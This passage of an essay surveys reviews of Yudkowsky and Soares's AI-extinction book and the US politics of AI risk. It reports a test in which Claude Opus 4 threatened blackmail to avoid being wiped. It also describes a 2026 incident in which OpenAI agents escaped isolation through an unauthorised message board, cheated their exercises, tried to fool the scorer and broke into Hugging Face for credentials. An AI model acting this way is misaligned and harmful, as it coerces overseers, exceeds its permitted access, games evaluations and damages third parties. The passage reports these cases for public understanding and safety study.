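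Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, replied that the book defines "intelligence" on page 4 and "superintelligence" on page 20. Scott Alexander, who found something useful in every other review, called Marche's "remarkably bad" and cited Adler's point. Adler was right about "intelligence", which the book defines as the work of predicting the world plus the work of steering it. The reviewer for Reason quoted that definition to attack it. Adler gave the page for the definition of "superintelligence" but not the wording. Marche could have made a better criticism by arguing that the definitions were too loose to support the book's conclusion, instead of saying there were none.

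Grace Byron reviewed the book for the Washington Post, and the Las Vegas Review-Journal reprinted part of her review under the title *Could AI be a truly apocalyptic threat?* She compared the world of AI to "an arcane religion" and brought up Roko's Basilisk, an idea from Yudkowsky's web forum LessWrong that a future AI might punish anyone who had failed to help create it, though she acknowledged that the book mostly avoids such notions. She also complained about vague instructions, too many fables, and a tone that reminded her of "two aggrieved patriarchs tired of being ignored". She found the predictions terrifying and not all equally convincing, but spent more of the review on the book's tone than on which predictions failed to convince her.

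In the Atlantic, Adam Becker called the book "tendentious and rambling" and said that Yudkowsky and Soares had not made a scientific case based on evidence. He did not think they were in it for the money, and wrote that they were "just wrong". The headline, "The Useful Idiots of AI Doomsaying", implied that they were helping the industry without realising it, which was the industry-interest objection without the charge of greed. The magazine had no settled line. It also published an article by Yudkowsky and Soares, and in August it ran *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (Wong, 2025), with a headline that called the same people "harder to dismiss", by the writer of its "decoy" article two years before.

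Steven Levy of the technology magazine Wired felt instinctively that the scenarios were "too bizarre to be true", and he thought the proposed ban even less likely than extinction, but he could not be sure the book was wrong. He was bothered by a study in which an AI system contemplated blackmail. Wood described a similar experiment in more detail. Researchers told Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 that its servers would be wiped at five o'clock, and gave it access to fake emails suggesting that an executive was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the executive unless he cancelled the wipe. The researchers had planted the emails, so the experiment shows what a model can do but gives little indication of how often one would do it. Still, reviewers of Bostrom's book in 2014 had no comparable experiment to cite.

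The two favourable American pieces were Wood's and one by Kevin Canfield, who found the arguments powerful and recommended the book in the San Francisco Chronicle. Wood gave more room to critics than most admirers did. Brooks told him that the story about Sable was "crap", that AI has no goals of its own, and that anyone chased by a killer robot could shut the door, because the robot couldn't open it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson put the chance of AI killing everyone at 2% or higher. He wanted safety testing and an international body able to pause the work, but thought a risk of that size had to be weighed against the diseases and other dangers AI might help with.

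*If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, in the new liberal magazine The Argument, is the most useful of the mixed reviews because its author set out to ask only whether the book was right. The reviewer agreed that nobody could contain a superintelligence, and compared human plans for doing so to five-year-olds plotting to steal cookies. But the book also assumes, without much argument, that no one can build a superintelligence without giving it long-term goals of its own. The reviewer thought most people who disagree with the book are imagining a much better ChatGPT, not a hostile machine that humans outwit. The book also assumes that waiting for clearer warnings makes no sense. The reviewer was unsure both before and after reading it whether people could safely shape what an AI wants, but thought it outrageous that companies were trying to build a superintelligence at all.

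Reason published its review a few months after the others. In *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, Chilson (2026) argued that the book's definition of intelligence assumes its conclusion. An economist can understand a market without directing it, and Google Maps can predict a traffic jam but can't clear one. If Yudkowsky and Soares count steering as part of intelligence, then any intelligent system acts on the world by definition, and they never have to show that it would. Chilson added that language models only predict, and that the parts of an AI agent that set goals and make plans are ordinary software that engineers can inspect.

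The point about definitions is fair, but a definition can't make a machine harmless, and companies are trying to build machines that steer, whatever people call them. The claim about agents was already out of date when he made it. Companies were training the language models themselves to plan and carry out long tasks, which meant that much of the planning happened inside the models, where nobody can read it.

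Chilson also pointed out that markets predict and steer, that no one fully understands or controls them, and that they have made people rich. Ted Chiang had also compared superintelligence to capitalism in 2017, but he was criticizing technology companies. Markets are a poor guide to what a superintelligence would do, since they depend on living people to buy and sell. Chilson's objection about limits was stronger. Some systems, such as economies and ecologies, cannot be predicted by any shortcut, so a superintelligence would face much of the uncertainty that human planners face. This counts against total control but is less reassuring about harm, because humans have nearly driven chimpanzees extinct without being able to predict an ecosystem.

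### Collier's criticism

The most damaging review was Clara Collier's *More Was Possible*, published in Asterisk, a magazine close to effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good. Collier describes herself as a rationalist and says that she too worries seriously about superintelligent AI, but she found the book less coherent than the blog posts Yudkowsky had written nearly twenty years earlier.

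She concentrated on "fast takeoff", the idea that AI will jump from below human ability to far above it in a short time. In the old posts this was a central and openly defended claim. In the book it gets two sentences in the introduction. Yet Collier thinks that much of the book depends on it:

1. The authors say humanity gets only one attempt at controlling a superintelligence.
2. That is true if the superintelligence is so unlike earlier systems that studying them teaches us nothing.
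3. It would be that different if AI improved in a sudden leap.
4. If AI improves gradually, even quite quickly, engineers can learn from the failures of weaker systems and may catch a dangerous one before it can win.
5. So without the leap, the authors have no good reason to be nearly certain of failure.

In reply to an earlier version of Collier's essay, Yudkowsky said that his arguments do not depend on fast takeoff. He has a point that gradual progress could still be dangerous. There will still be a first system that could take over if it tried, and tests on weaker systems might not carry over to it, just as rockets that did well in the laboratory sometimes explode on their first launch. But the rocket comparison is a reason to expect some failures, not a 99.5% failure rate. Collier is right that the book's near-certainty needs further support, which the book doesn't supply.

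Collier's second criticism was about the claim that AI is "grown, not crafted". Yudkowsky had already concluded in 2006 that an AI's values would be alien, when he expected programmers to write AI by hand. Collier argued that if he reached the same conclusion about both kinds of AI, the fact that today's systems are grown can't add much support to it. It might even weaken his case, because companies grow these systems from human writing. Yudkowsky and Soares's example of an alien mind is "Sydney", the Microsoft chatbot that tried to break up a New York Times reporter's marriage, but Collier observed that a jealous ex-girlfriend is not very alien. Such outbursts had also become extremely rare among ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users. She agreed that the methods that tamed chatbots might fail on more capable systems, but complained that Yudkowsky and Soares used present-day AI as evidence when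 it suited them and called it irrelevant when it didn't.

The economist Robin Hanson, who had criticised Bostrom's account of fast growth, thought the argument proved far too much. In his view, it required that training tells us nothing about what a system will later want, and that people lose all influence early on. People might instead have a long period in which to reward some behaviour and discourage the rest. Mowshowitz answered that the authors never claimed training tells us nothing, which is correct if they mean only that it is an unreliable guide. That weaker claim is easier to believe but gives less support to their certainty.

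### Compared with 2014

The table lists the main criticisms, separating objections to the argument from complaints about the authors, their prose or their admirers. It leaves out other people's doubts that a reviewer only reported.

| Reviewer | Outlet, country and leaning | Verdict | Against the argument | Against authors, style or following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shariatmadari | Guardian, UK, left | Favourable | None | None |
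| Whipple | Times, UK, right | Favourable | None | None |
| UnHerd | UK, hard to place | Favourable | Overconfident | None |
| Leslie | Observer, UK, left | Mixed | Timing; doom unlikely | Glee |
| Marcus | Times Literary Supplement, UK, literary | Mixed | Danger overstated | None |
| Aron | New Scientist, UK, science | Hostile | No-mind; distraction; Pascal's wager | None |
| Ball | Spectator, UK, right | Hostile | Missing steps; treaty could start a war | Parables; sect |
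| Watkins | New Statesman, UK, left | Hostile | None | Sect; not a serious person |
| Canfield | San Francisco Chronicle, US, city paper | Favourable | None | None |
| Wood | Spectator, US edition, right | Favourable | None | None |
| Levy | Wired, US, technology | Mixed | Too bizarre; ban improbable | None |
| The Argument | US, liberal | Mixed | Two premises undefended | Badly edited |
| Marche | New York Times, US, left | Hostile | Terms undefined | Sect; tiresome |
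| Byron | Washington Post, US, left | Mostly hostile | Vague remedies | Sect; parables; tone |
| Becker | Atlantic, US, left | Hostile | No-evidence | Condescending; helps the industry |
| Chilson | Reason, US, libertarian | Hostile | No-mind; limits; no-evidence | Parables |
| Collier | Asterisk, US, effective altruist | Hostile to the book | Fast takeoff undefended | Won't change their minds |

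Seven of the eight pieces in the earlier table are comparable. The eighth, Impett's, was about a different book and came out in 2018.

| | Bostrom's book | Yudkowsky and Soares's book |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 7 | 17 |
| Favourable | 4 (57%) | 5 (29%) |
| Mixed or no verdict | 2 (29%) | 4 (24%) |
| Hostile | 1 (14%) | 8 (47%) |
| Timing objection | 2 (29%) | 1 (6%) |
| No-mind objection | 1 (14%) | 2 (12%) |
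| Sect objection | 0 | 4 (24%) |

Almost half the reviews were hostile, compared with one in seven for Bostrom's book in 2014. The two books are too different for this to show that reviewers had become more sceptical of the danger. Bostrom was an Oxford professor who published with a university press, took no position on dates and asked for more research, while Yudkowsky left school early, writes fan fiction and wants to bomb data centres. At least nine of the seventeen reviewers thought the danger real or could not rule it out, including Collier, whose review counts as hostile. The Economist had recommended Bostrom's book without believing its forecast. Collier and Transformer's reviewer, Shakeel Hashim, did roughly the reverse. Hashim thought the book should be a wake-up call but found it a chore to read.

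The timing objection nearly disappeared. Leslie was the only one of the seventeen reviewers who relied on it, and doubts about dates no longer led as readily to dismissal. The columnist Matthew Yglesias endorsed the book's warning while doubting that superintelligence was close. The no-mind objection was about as common as before, though Chilson based his version on how language models work and did not discuss consciousness, which had been Searle's whole subject. The sect objection was the clearest addition. All four reviewers who raised it were hostile, and they had more evidence for it than anyone reviewing Bostrom, since Yudkowsky does have a following with its own forum and vocabulary.

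British reviews were somewhat more favourable than American ones in both years. Three of the four British reviews of Bostrom were favourable, against one of the three American ones. In 2025, three of eight British reviews and two of nine American ones were favourable, a gap that one more good American review would nearly have closed. Political leaning explains little in Britain, where the left-leaning Guardian and the right-leaning Times agreed and the Spectator published conflicting reviews. In America the big liberal outlets were all hostile, but there are few reviews from conservative outlets to compare them with. Neither tally includes anything from National Review, the Wall Street Journal, Jacobin or The Nation.

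Two outlets, the Guardian and Reason, reviewed both this book and Bostrom's. The Guardian became more receptive, first calling it unwise to dismiss Bostrom and later telling readers to take Yudkowsky and Soares seriously. Reason became more critical, first accepting Bostrom's "strong case" and later calling Yudkowsky and Soares's proposals "astoundingly casual authoritarianism". Different people wrote the reviews, but the proposed remedy probably explains more of Reason's change. A libertarian magazine could agree with Bostrom about the danger without compromising its principles, but agreeing with Yudkowsky and Soares would have meant accepting a worldwide ban enforced by airstrikes.

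## How AI risk became a party question in the United States

Bostrom had asked for more research, which required very little of politicians. From 2023, people who feared a catastrophe asked for laws, and politicians had to decide whether to vote for those laws. By 2025 the White House was treating the fear as a left-wing cause, although some of Donald Trump's best-known supporters shared it and some leading California Democrats did not.

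### The hearings of 2023

Sam Altman presented his proposal for licensing AI companies to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, was the chair, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was the senior Republican. Hawley wondered whether AI would be more like the printing press or the atom bomb. Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier view that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of its effect on jobs. The senators were ready to regulate AI, but it isn't clear that all of them understood the danger they were hearing about.

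In July the subcommittee heard from Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. In September Blumenthal and Hawley published a plan for an independent body that would license companies working on advanced AI. Hawley was one of the most conservative members of the Senate, and his involvement made the catastrophe argument harder to call left-wing that autumn.

### Andreessen's essays

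Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI companies, opposed such rules. His firm, a16z, published his essay "Why AI Will Save the World" in June 2023, a week after the Statement on AI Risk. He wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington, according to *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’* (Shin, 2023).

Most of Andreessen's objections were old. He wrote that AI has no goals and will no more come alive than a toaster will (the no-mind objection), and that evolution never prepared it to fight for survival (the projection objection). He asked what the testable hypothesis was (the no-evidence objection) and called believers a "millenarian apocalypse cult" (the sect objection). For the industry-interest objection, he borrowed an economists' story about Prohibition, in which sincere "Baptists" who wanted to ban alcohol gave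 cover to "bootleggers" who profited from selling it illegally. In his version, the bootleggers were executives who wanted rules that would keep out competitors, and researchers whose salaries depended on alarm. His question about a testable hypothesis is fair. The toaster comparison is no stronger than when Floridi used it in 2014, because Andreessen didn't answer the replies to Searle.

The essay's political argument was newer. Andreessen treated the fear that AI would kill everyone and the fear that it would spread hate speech as parts of one movement. He compared the second to the fight over what social media companies should remove, and told readers not to "let the thought police suppress AI". He grouped the two fears together partly because he mistakenly thought "AI alignment" was a term used by people worried about social harms, when it was what people worried about extinction called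 their own subject. A conservative angry about content moderation could conclude from the essay that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Timnit Gebru were on the same side, though they agreed about very little.

In October 2023 Marc Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which listed "existential risk", "trust and safety" and "tech ethics" among the enemies of progress. *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*, published in Faster, Please! by the writer of the book "The Conservative Futurist", found not a single word of the manifesto to disagree with. Andreessen, who had endorsed Hillary Clinton in 2016, endorsed Trump in July 2024.

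### Effective altruism, the fellows and the OpenAI board

Effective altruists rank causes by how much good they expect a given amount of money or work to do. They multiply the size of an outcome by its probability, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of eight billion deaths counts as eight million deaths, more than malaria causes in a decade. Those who also count the people who would never be born get a far larger number. Many effective altruists therefore rank extinction from AI near the top, even if they think it unlikely. The weakness of this ranking is that it depends on a probability nobody can measure. Sam Bankman-Fried, a donor whose cryptocurrency exchange collapsed in November 2022, also embarrassed the movement.

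*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023), published by Politico in October 2023, reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money came mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, and passed through a non-profit called the Horizon Institute. One fellow in Blumenthal's office had come straight from OpenAI. Open Philanthropy had also given RAND, a large think tank, more than $15 million that year to study AI and biological threats. In April a RAND researcher, Jeff Alstott, had circulated a licensing proposal and asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff. In September he testified in the Senate,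 and the Republican Mitt Romney said that such testimony had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

Bordelon documented the money and the placements well, but he did not show that any fellow had changed a bill. Horizon denied choosing fellows for their beliefs about AI. But Open Philanthropy had written in a 2022 document that the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also claimed to value "ideological diversity". One of Anthropic's founders had publicly opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners", which was further evidence against the theory that the network served the big AI companies.

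The critics in Bordelon's Politico article were complaining from the left about corporate influence. Deborah Raji, a Berkeley researcher, feared that senators would neglect bias and misinformation, and that licences would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had co-written the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called the focus on cataclysm "speculative science fiction". The fellows worked in the offices of both parties, including those of the Republican senators Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Conservative outlets used most of the same facts to complain about left-wing influence. The Daily Caller News Foundation's first sentence called the foundation that funded the fellows "left-wing", which Politico's opening had not. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* added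 that the head of RAND had told colleagues its work had informed a coming White House order on AI.

On 17 November, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Two of the four directors who voted him out, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism. Nearly all the staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he was back in charge within five days. Many commentators called the dismissal a coup by people who feared AI, and the investor Vinod Khosla blamed the directors' "religion" of effective altruism.

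The evidence for this was thin. The board had complained about Altman's honesty, and Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for part of that week, said it had not removed him over any specific disagreement about safety. But a jury had convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud two weeks earlier, and many newspaper readers first heard of effective altruism that month as the philosophy of a fraudster and of the people who had nearly wrecked OpenAI.

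### California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the first American bill to set off a national argument about AI catastrophe. Senate Bill 1047 covered only models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, as ETO AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* records. That was more computing than any company had publicly admitted to using. Developers of such a model would have had to:

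- write a safety plan and disclose it
- test whether the model could cause or enable "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or an attack on the power grid
- keep the ability to shut down the copies they controlled
- hold the model back if the risk was unreasonable.

California's SB 1047 would have let the state attorney general sue a developer whose carelessness led to a disaster. It would also have protected whistleblowers and set up a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. Most of the harms it covered involved people misusing AI. Although the State Assembly's analysis referred to shutting down "rogue models", legislators could vote for the bill without believing that an AI system would ever escape human control.

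| | For the bill | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | Wiener; most of the legislature | Nancy Pelosi; eight members of Congress; the mayor of San Francisco; Governor Gavin Newsom |
| AI companies | Anthropic (cautiously, after amendments); Elon Musk's xAI | OpenAI, Google, Meta |
| Others | Center for AI Safety; the actors' union SAG-AFTRA | Andreessen's firm; Mozilla; Andrew Ng |

Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) described the bill as dividing the technology industry. Three large companies opposed it, which doesn't fit well with Andreessen's "bootleggers" theory that big firms will welcome rules their smaller rivals can't afford. Musk called the decision "a tough call" but supported the bill, and Wiener admitted that he and Musk weren't fans of each other.

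Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, made the main case against the bill in a letter that House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published. She wrote that it addressed "hypothetical existential risks" while ignoring misinformation, discrimination and deepfakes. She also argued that it required companies to follow safety standards that did not exist yet, and that developers would stop giving their models away if they could be liable for how other people used them. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) names the seven California Democrats who joined her in a second letter to Newsom. One was Ro Khanna, who represents part of Silicon Valley and wanted rules to protect workers.

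Lofgren was right that the science of testing was immature. Her warning that "kill switches" would ruin any business built on an open model was weaker, because developers would not have needed a switch for copies that other people had downloaded. Her main point was that talk of catastrophe distracted from present harms. Gebru had raised that objection against the AI companies the year before, and now it helped the largest of them defeat a bill. Republicans liked the objection too. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, said the real risks were deepfakes, surveillance and foreign manipulation, not "an army of robots with red laser eyes".

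Editorial writers did not split into clear camps over California's AI bill either. The Los Angeles Times' *Why California should lead on AI regulation* (2024) supported it, arguing that good laws on deepfakes don't remove the need to prevent worse things later, and that technology leaders often ask for regulation in general but fight each actual proposal. An op-ed in the same paper (2024) granted that the objections were "not frivolous" but wanted Newsom to sign, because a veto would signal that no regulation was acceptable until a disaster happened. TIME, which had printed Yudkowsky's call for airstrikes seventeen months earlier, published *The Problem With California's AI Bill* (2024), which called the bill a grave mistake. The Financial Times preferred federal rules, and the Center for AI Policy's *Letter to the Editors of the Financial Times Re* (2024) replied that Congress was not going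 to pass any.

The legislature passed the bill by about three to one in each house, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he thought a law covering only the largest models might give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller ones could be just as dangerous. Andreessen thanked him for choosing growth over "safetyism, doomerism, and decline". *Newsom Intelligently Wields Veto Pen*, by Greenhut in the conservative American Spectator, praised the Democratic governor for resisting "the nation's most progressive Legislature". The socialist magazines Jacobin and Current Affairs had supported the bill, as had Musk.

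Scott Alexander wrote on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that he had found nobody who opposed the bill for leaving out small models, which makes Newsom's reason look like a convenient one. Alexander suspected that Newsom was returning favors to rich donors, including the investors Ron Conway and Reid Hoffman, but he was guessing at motives from what anonymous supporters of the bill said. A simpler explanation for why Democrats fought one another over the bill is that they held more than two thirds of the legislature, so Republicans could not decide the outcome, and the companies were in Democratic districts. Newsom began his message by noting that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and those companies' employees were among Lofgren's and Khanna's constituents. The usual party division still appeared where a vote was close enough to reveal it. KQED reported that the Assembly's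 appropriations committee passed the bill along party lines.

### The Republican leadership chooses a side

Republicans adopted their national platform in July 2024, while California was still debating Wiener's AI safety bill. They promised to repeal Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which they said "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas on the development of this technology". The order, signed in October 2023, told federal agencies to address discrimination. It also made companies report safety tests on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold Wiener's bill later used. The platform did not separate the order's safety rules from its discrimination rules, and Andreessen had also treated the two issues as one a year earlier. Trump revoked the whole order on his first day back in office.

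In February 2025 Vice-President J. D. Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that nobody would win the future by "hand-wringing about safety". He also objected that talk of AI safety served the industry's interests, as Matteo Wong had in the Atlantic in 2023. That May he told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI takes over within a few years. Asked about a pause in AI development, he objected that China might not pause too.

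Republicans split over state regulation of AI in 2025. In May, House Republicans passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Supporters said that companies could not work under fifty sets of rules. Marjorie Taylor Greene, one of Trump's most loyal allies in the House, admitted that she had voted for the bill without noticing the provision, and turned against the provision. In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas offered a shorter ban with exceptions to win over Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who wanted to protect children and her state's musicians. She accepted, then changed her mind and proposed removing the ban. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

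That vote is a poor measure of how many senators feared a catastrophe. Many of them objected to losing state laws on child safety, cloned voices or deepfakes, and some Republicans objected on principle to Congress overriding the states. Cruz voted for removal once he had lost. The vote does show that the White House could not count on Republicans to protect AI companies from regulation. Trump tried again in December with an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. By March 2026, according to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, he was still trying to override the states but was accepting some rules on child safety and electricity prices. Those subjects have little to do with losing control of AI.

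### Sacks, Anthropic and the populist right

David Sacks, a venture capitalist whom Trump had put in charge of AI policy, was the administration's most persistent critic of "doomers". In August 2025 he wrote that they had been wrong to predict that one company's model would improve itself and leave the others far behind, because the leading models had stayed close together. This is a reasonable argument against a sudden leap in ability, a step in Yudkowsky and Soares's book that Clara Collier found undefended. It is less reassuring about the possibility that several companies will reach superintelligence at about the same time.

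On 14 October Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was frightening people to get rules that would suit itself. He was replying to an essay in which Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, described his fear of what AI was becoming. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, also quotes Sacks as blaming Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy". According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, Clark called the attack "perplexing", since the company agreed with the administration about many things.

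Anthropic did want regulation. It had opposed the ten-year ban on state laws, and *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that it was the only major AI company to back SB 53, a milder successor to SB 1047 that Newsom signed that September. The law mainly required the leading companies to disclose more about their safety work, so it was poorly suited to shutting out start-up competitors.

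Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, argued that effective altruists and the "AI safety industrial complex" had traditionally allied with the left and were angry at losing influence. This is partly true, because Moskovitz has given heavily to Democrats. But Democrats had blocked SB 1047, and Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill, advised Musk's company.

Hoffman's behaviour suggests that Krishnan's description was starting to come true anyway. In 2024 he was one of the rich Democrats working against SB 1047. In October 2025 he called Anthropic "one of the good guys", and Sacks answered that Hoffman was the leading funder of "lawfare and dirty tricks against President Trump". Hoffman disclosed that his firm had invested in Anthropic, so he also had a financial reason to praise it. Musk, who had supported SB 1047, now endorsed Sacks. Amodei tried to stay out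 of the party division by saying he strongly agreed with Vance.

Eight days after Sacks's attack, the Future of Life Institute released a short statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. Hinton and Bengio signed it. So did Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, and Susan Rice, who had worked in the Obama and Biden White Houses. Bannon had been attacking Silicon Valley's influence over Trump for months, and he saw Sacks and his friends as oligarchs enriching themselves at the expense of Trump's voters.

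Hawley's dissent had more legislative detail. In September he and Blumenthal had proposed a bill requiring companies to submit advanced models to the Department of Energy before release, to be tested for dangers including loss of control. His party's leaders had moved a long way from the licensing plan he and Blumenthal had proposed two years earlier, but he hadn't. He also gave reasons that few Democrats would have used, telling a conference of national conservatives that the people building AI wanted to transcend human nature and that their project was at odds with the dignity of ordinary workers.

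### The quarrel on the left

Progressives mostly agreed that AI companies had too much power, but they disagreed about whether AI might really get out of control or whether that was a story the companies told.

*The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay by O'Sullivan that Noema published in December 2025, is the fullest statement of the second view. O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities in Cork, combines the industry-interest and distraction objections. He argues that executives who warn about superintelligence present themselves as humanity's reluctant guardians, a role that gives them reason to ask for a great deal of money and very little interference. Meanwhile, he says, the public debates an imaginary machine and forgets the warehouse workers whose movements an algorithm dictates and the moderators who watch videos of abuse so that software can learn to recognise it. He takes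 the OpenAI crisis as proof because he thinks Microsoft's money decided it.

The OpenAI episode is good evidence for the claim that commercial interests prevail when they conflict with caution, but it counts against the claim that the caution was insincere, since the directors risked the company and lost their seats. O'Sullivan's evidence about governments is also out of date. He cites Biden's executive order to show that regulators prioritise speculative dangers over present ones, but Trump had revoked the order eleven months earlier. By the time O'Sullivan was writing, the politicians offering AI companies minimal regulation were the ones who called the fear of superintelligence a fraud.

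Other writers on the left had become more receptive to the warnings. Jacobin described the fight over SB 1047 as "capitalism versus humanity", with trillion-dollar companies on one side and civil society on the other. Nathan Robinson, the editor of Current Affairs, had assumed that most talk of AI's power was hype, partly because it came from people who had oversold cryptocurrency. He changed his mind after using the products, and by 2024 he feared, among many other things, that a badly programmed AI could do some catastrophic new harm. Alexander thought the bill had helped persuade socialists who had taken people like him for stooges of the technology companies, because they could now see those people fighting the companies. Senator Bernie Sanders combined attacks on the billionaires who owned AI with concern about its dangers. In November 2025 he shared a stage with Hinton to discuss those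 dangers, including that people might lose control of AI.

The two camps' practical proposals differ less than their language suggests. O'Sullivan suggests that developers might have to demonstrate safety before releasing a system, and that international agreements could limit the most dangerous research. Hinton and Bengio want both measures. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy who opposed SB 1047, saw early that an alliance was possible. After the veto, he warned safety advocates against joining unions and "misinformation crusaders" in a general campaign against AI, which he thought would turn them into "just another generic left-wing cause".

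### Between the parties or inside them

The main evidence that AI risk divides left and right comes from the Biden and Trump administrations. The Biden administration required companies to report on their largest models. The Trump administration revoked that requirement, mocked the people who had wanted it, and tried to stop the states from replacing it. To someone who follows only the White House, AI risk has looked like a partisan issue since January 2025.

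Each party is also divided internally. Among Republicans, Hawley and Bannon opposed Sacks, and among Democrats, Wiener opposed Pelosi. In a poll with neutral wording agreed on by supporters and opponents of SB 1047, Californians favoured the bill by 62% to 25%, with strong support among both Democrats and Republicans. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to AI politics, divides the field into six groups, including two populist movements that belong to opposite parties but both oppose the technology companies.

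People who spend money on elections also concluded that a candidate's party did not settle where the candidate stood on AI. Leading the Future, the campaign network that Andreessen, his partner Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president helped to fund for the 2026 midterms, had one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans. So did Public First, the rival network, to which Anthropic gave $40 million. In November, though, the Democrats whom Public First backed did much better than its Republicans.

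The parties differ more reliably in the reasons their members give. Republicans who fear AI are likely to talk about children, workers and men in California who want to replace human beings, while Democrats are likely to talk about monopoly and discrimination. Very few politicians in either party have publicly debated whether an AI system would have a reason to resist shutdown, the part of the argument that Searle, Russell and Mitchell disputed for years.

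## The arguments of autumn 2026

Until the summer of 2026, people who argued about an AI catastrophe had to rely on thought experiments, analogies and laboratory tests. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. By mid-September, the head of Anthropic had called on the industry to slow down, the president had called the danger a hoax, and most Americans in one poll had said that AI might destroy humanity.

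### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI had been testing its agents on a series of hacking exercises. METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, examined the agents' behaviour afterwards. Greenblatt (2026) summarised their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

About 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July, although each was supposed to be working alone in a sealed environment. One agent had set up the board after concluding that it could not solve its exercise honestly. Within a few hours, more than fifty others were posting, and together they soon found a way to cheat that worked across the exercises. They then spent days trying to fool the automatic scorer, which they wrongly thought might fail any agent that had obviously cheated. Some ended their own runs so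 that the rest could learn how the scorer worked. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. About 700 agents joined the attack, most often to try to learn more about the scoring.

The incident matters to the catastrophe argument partly because the motive was petty. OpenAI wanted to measure how well its agents could hack, and the agents pursued a high score instead. Researchers had seen the same kind of failure in small cases, such as the program that gathered keys and ignored the chests. This time it involved hundreds of systems and a company that had nothing to do with the test. Some agents also joined the attack to get shared infrastructure or credentials, roughly as the third premise predicts. Nobody had to decide whether the agents really wanted anything, the question that had occupied Searle and his critics.

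The incident gives much less support to the fourth premise, that humans would lose. It injured nobody, and Greenblatt reports that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Most of the activity came from an internal model that the investigators called "highly persistent". In *Roundup #87*, the economics blogger Noah Smith (2026) wrote that OpenAI had told its agents to be relentless and never give up, so a critic could say that the company got the behavior it had asked for. That objection is fair, but companies will keep asking for persistence because an agent that gives up easily isn't very useful.

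The investigation covered only one week and used transcripts that OpenAI supplied. The agreement with OpenAI excluded the quality of the company's safeguards and the extent of the damage. OpenAI itself said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May.

Two weeks after the period that METR and Redwood studied, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), they asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. They did not yet ask for a slowdown. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

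### A week in September

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on 8 September and left the industry. He wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, set out his reasons more carefully than most reporters did. Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. He said researchers saw the hazards and carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also said private companies should not make such a decision alone.

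The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," he wrote of the chance that AI would kill everyone. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to find one.

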